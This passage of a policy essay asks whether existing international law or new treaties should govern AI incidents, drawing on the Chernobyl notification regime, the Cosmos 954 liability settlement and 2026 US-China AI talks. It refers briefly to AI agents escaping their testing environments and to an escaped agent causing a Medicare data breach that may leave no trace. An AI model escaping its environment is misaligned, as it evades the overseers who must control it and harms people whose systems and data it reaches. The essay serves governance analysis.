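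Negotiators worked so quickly partly because the IAEA already existed and had published non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. States took much longer to settle harder questions, adopting a convention on reactor safety only in 1994 and raising the minimum liability under the Vienna Convention only in 1997.

Nor has a precise duty always produced a warning. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals and suspected a Russian reprocessing plant, but Russia denied it and no state reported an accident. (The levels over most of Europe were too low to endanger health, so the duty to notify may not have arisen.)

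### Cosmos 954: liability without fault

States agreed on rules for space activities before a disaster happened. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need its authorisation and "continuing supervision". The Liability Convention of 1972 made launching states absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For damage to another state's satellite in space, liability depends on fault. The difference makes sense because people on the ground can't avoid a falling satellite or easily find out why it fell.

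On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The search and clean-up cost Canada about C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 in 1979, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without acknowledging liability under the convention.

Although Canada could rely on the convention, it had also invoked general international law. It argued that the debris had violated its sovereignty and that absolute liability for space activities had become a general principle.

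A similar convention on AI would remove most of the difficulties for the hospitals' government, which would not have to show what the host state knew or whether the regulators had been diligent. It would still have to prove damage. The space convention covers death, injury, impaired health and loss of or damage to property, and deleted appointment records might not qualify.

### Did general law fail?

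The Soviet Union paid about half of Canada's claim when a liability treaty was in place, and paid other countries nothing after Chernobyl, when there was no such treaty. But the treaty may not explain the difference. Settling with Canada cost only C$3 million and ended a dispute with one country, while paying one victim of Chernobyl would have invited claims from much of Europe. The Soviet Union might have refused those claims even if it had joined a liability convention.

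General international law did not secure a timely warning from Moscow after Chernobyl, or a remedy afterwards. It was more useful as a starting point for negotiators, who could largely take the duty to warn for granted and work on its details.

Under the no-harm rule, a state that takes proper care owes nothing if harm occurs anyway, so states had to agree to a new rule to make such a state liable for damage caused by its satellites. Someone who argues that existing law is sufficient can accept a convention on warnings as a more precise version of an existing duty. But accepting absolute liability would mean conceding that existing law lacks something only new law can supply.

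Both precedents also involved events that other countries could detect. The Swedish alarms exposed the Chernobyl accident before Moscow disclosed it, and Canada could identify whose satellite had fallen. An escaped AI agent may leave no trace that its victims can recognise, and Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. An AI convention modelled on the nuclear notification convention would therefore do little unless host states also required their developers to look for escapes and report them.

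### What governments reached for in 2026

After the incidents of 2026, the two leading AI powers also turned first to warnings. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit in Washington between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and what the Chinese foreign ministry called a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House described the outcome in similar terms.

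On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each country would use the channel to notify the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи*, a report by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. That is close to the duty to warn in *Corfu Channel*, except that only one other country would receive the warning. Under this arrangement, the United States would have had no reason to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

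The channel is also less precise than the 1986 convention. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asks whether the text defines an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who will staff each end of the line. Lee also finds it unclear what would trigger a notification and what it would contain, but thinks that emergency warnings may be the minimum on which rivals can agree, and that other countries could build on them. The Cold War offers some support for Lee's view. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union, though competing fiercely, defined what they would report, agreeing to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon.

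Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account of an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side put this in a written statement. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Xi went beyond military uses and said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That statement directly concerns loss of control, but it is a political aim, and Xi did not present it as a legal duty. Officials scheduled the next round of the US-China AI dialogue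 for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News.

At home, the Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press reported as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce it. Outside auditors would be a real improvement on no checks, but due diligence demands more. *Pulp Mills* requires a state to adopt rules and enforce them, so a host state that relied on promises could struggle to show due diligence once a company broke one. By signing, the administration also made it harder to claim later that it had not known of the danger.

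Trump's statements about going further are hard to reconcile. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he says both he and Xi want regulations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

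In *HRC63*, his opening statement to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, UN human rights chief Volker Türk (2026) said that AI that escapes its testing environment "is AI that is too powerful". He called on countries that host AI or are part of its supply chains to unite around "agreed red lines", with independent verification. Global Issues' *AI* (2026) summarises the speech as a warning that the technology could become impossible to control without "binding rules". In the English parts of the speech, Türk does not say whether the red lines should take the form of a treaty.

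The High Commissioner's speech is good evidence of a gap in verification and agreed limits, but weaker evidence that states have no duties now. He is as well placed as anyone to remind host states that the right to life already binds them, but he spent this passage on what they should agree next and said that he would write to the companies himself. Presumably he thought a reminder would achieve little. A defender of the sufficiency argument could share that political judgment.

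Governments could take up his proposals at the UN. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where the new scientific panel presented a preliminary report. The Secretary-General announced four initiatives there, on child safety, building countries' AI capacity, funding and environmental transparency. Judging by their subjects, none deals with escaped systems. The scientific panel could collect evidence on escapes if governments asked it to, but it has no inspectors.

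### Which gaps need a treaty?

| What is missing | What could supply it |
|---|---|
| A power to stop a dangerous test or training run | National law |
| A duty on developers to detect escapes and report them to their government | National law |
| A test for when training must stop | Technical standards, once engineers have a reliable method; national regulators in the meantime |
| Prompt warnings to every country at risk | An existing UN body could collect contacts and pass on messages; a treaty could define the incidents and set deadlines |
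| Compensation from the developer without proof of fault | National law, with a treaty to help victims abroad and to set up shared funds |
| Payment by a host state that was not at fault | A treaty |
| Inspection by outsiders | The host state's consent, normally in a treaty |
| Limits on development that rivals can trust | A treaty with verification |
| A court that can hear a complaint against an unwilling state | That state's prior consent, usually in a treaty |

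A host state can supply the first two on its own, and arguably must if the no-harm rule covers AI. The treaty items mostly depend on other governments believing the host state or paying it. They are also the items that the United States and China have shown the least sign of accepting, so the need for a treaty does not make one likely.

The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change in March 2023, without the consent of the states most affected. The court could clarify whether the no-harm rule covers harm through software and whether a host state must require developers to report escapes by AI agents. Its opinion would not be binding and would not give engineers a way to contain an agent. The climate opinion took more than two years.

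National reporting rules would be quicker and wouldn't need a treaty. If American law had required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach within three days of discovering it, and US officials had been instructed to pass the report to a contact in the Australian government, Australia could have closed the hole in its portal about four weeks sooner.
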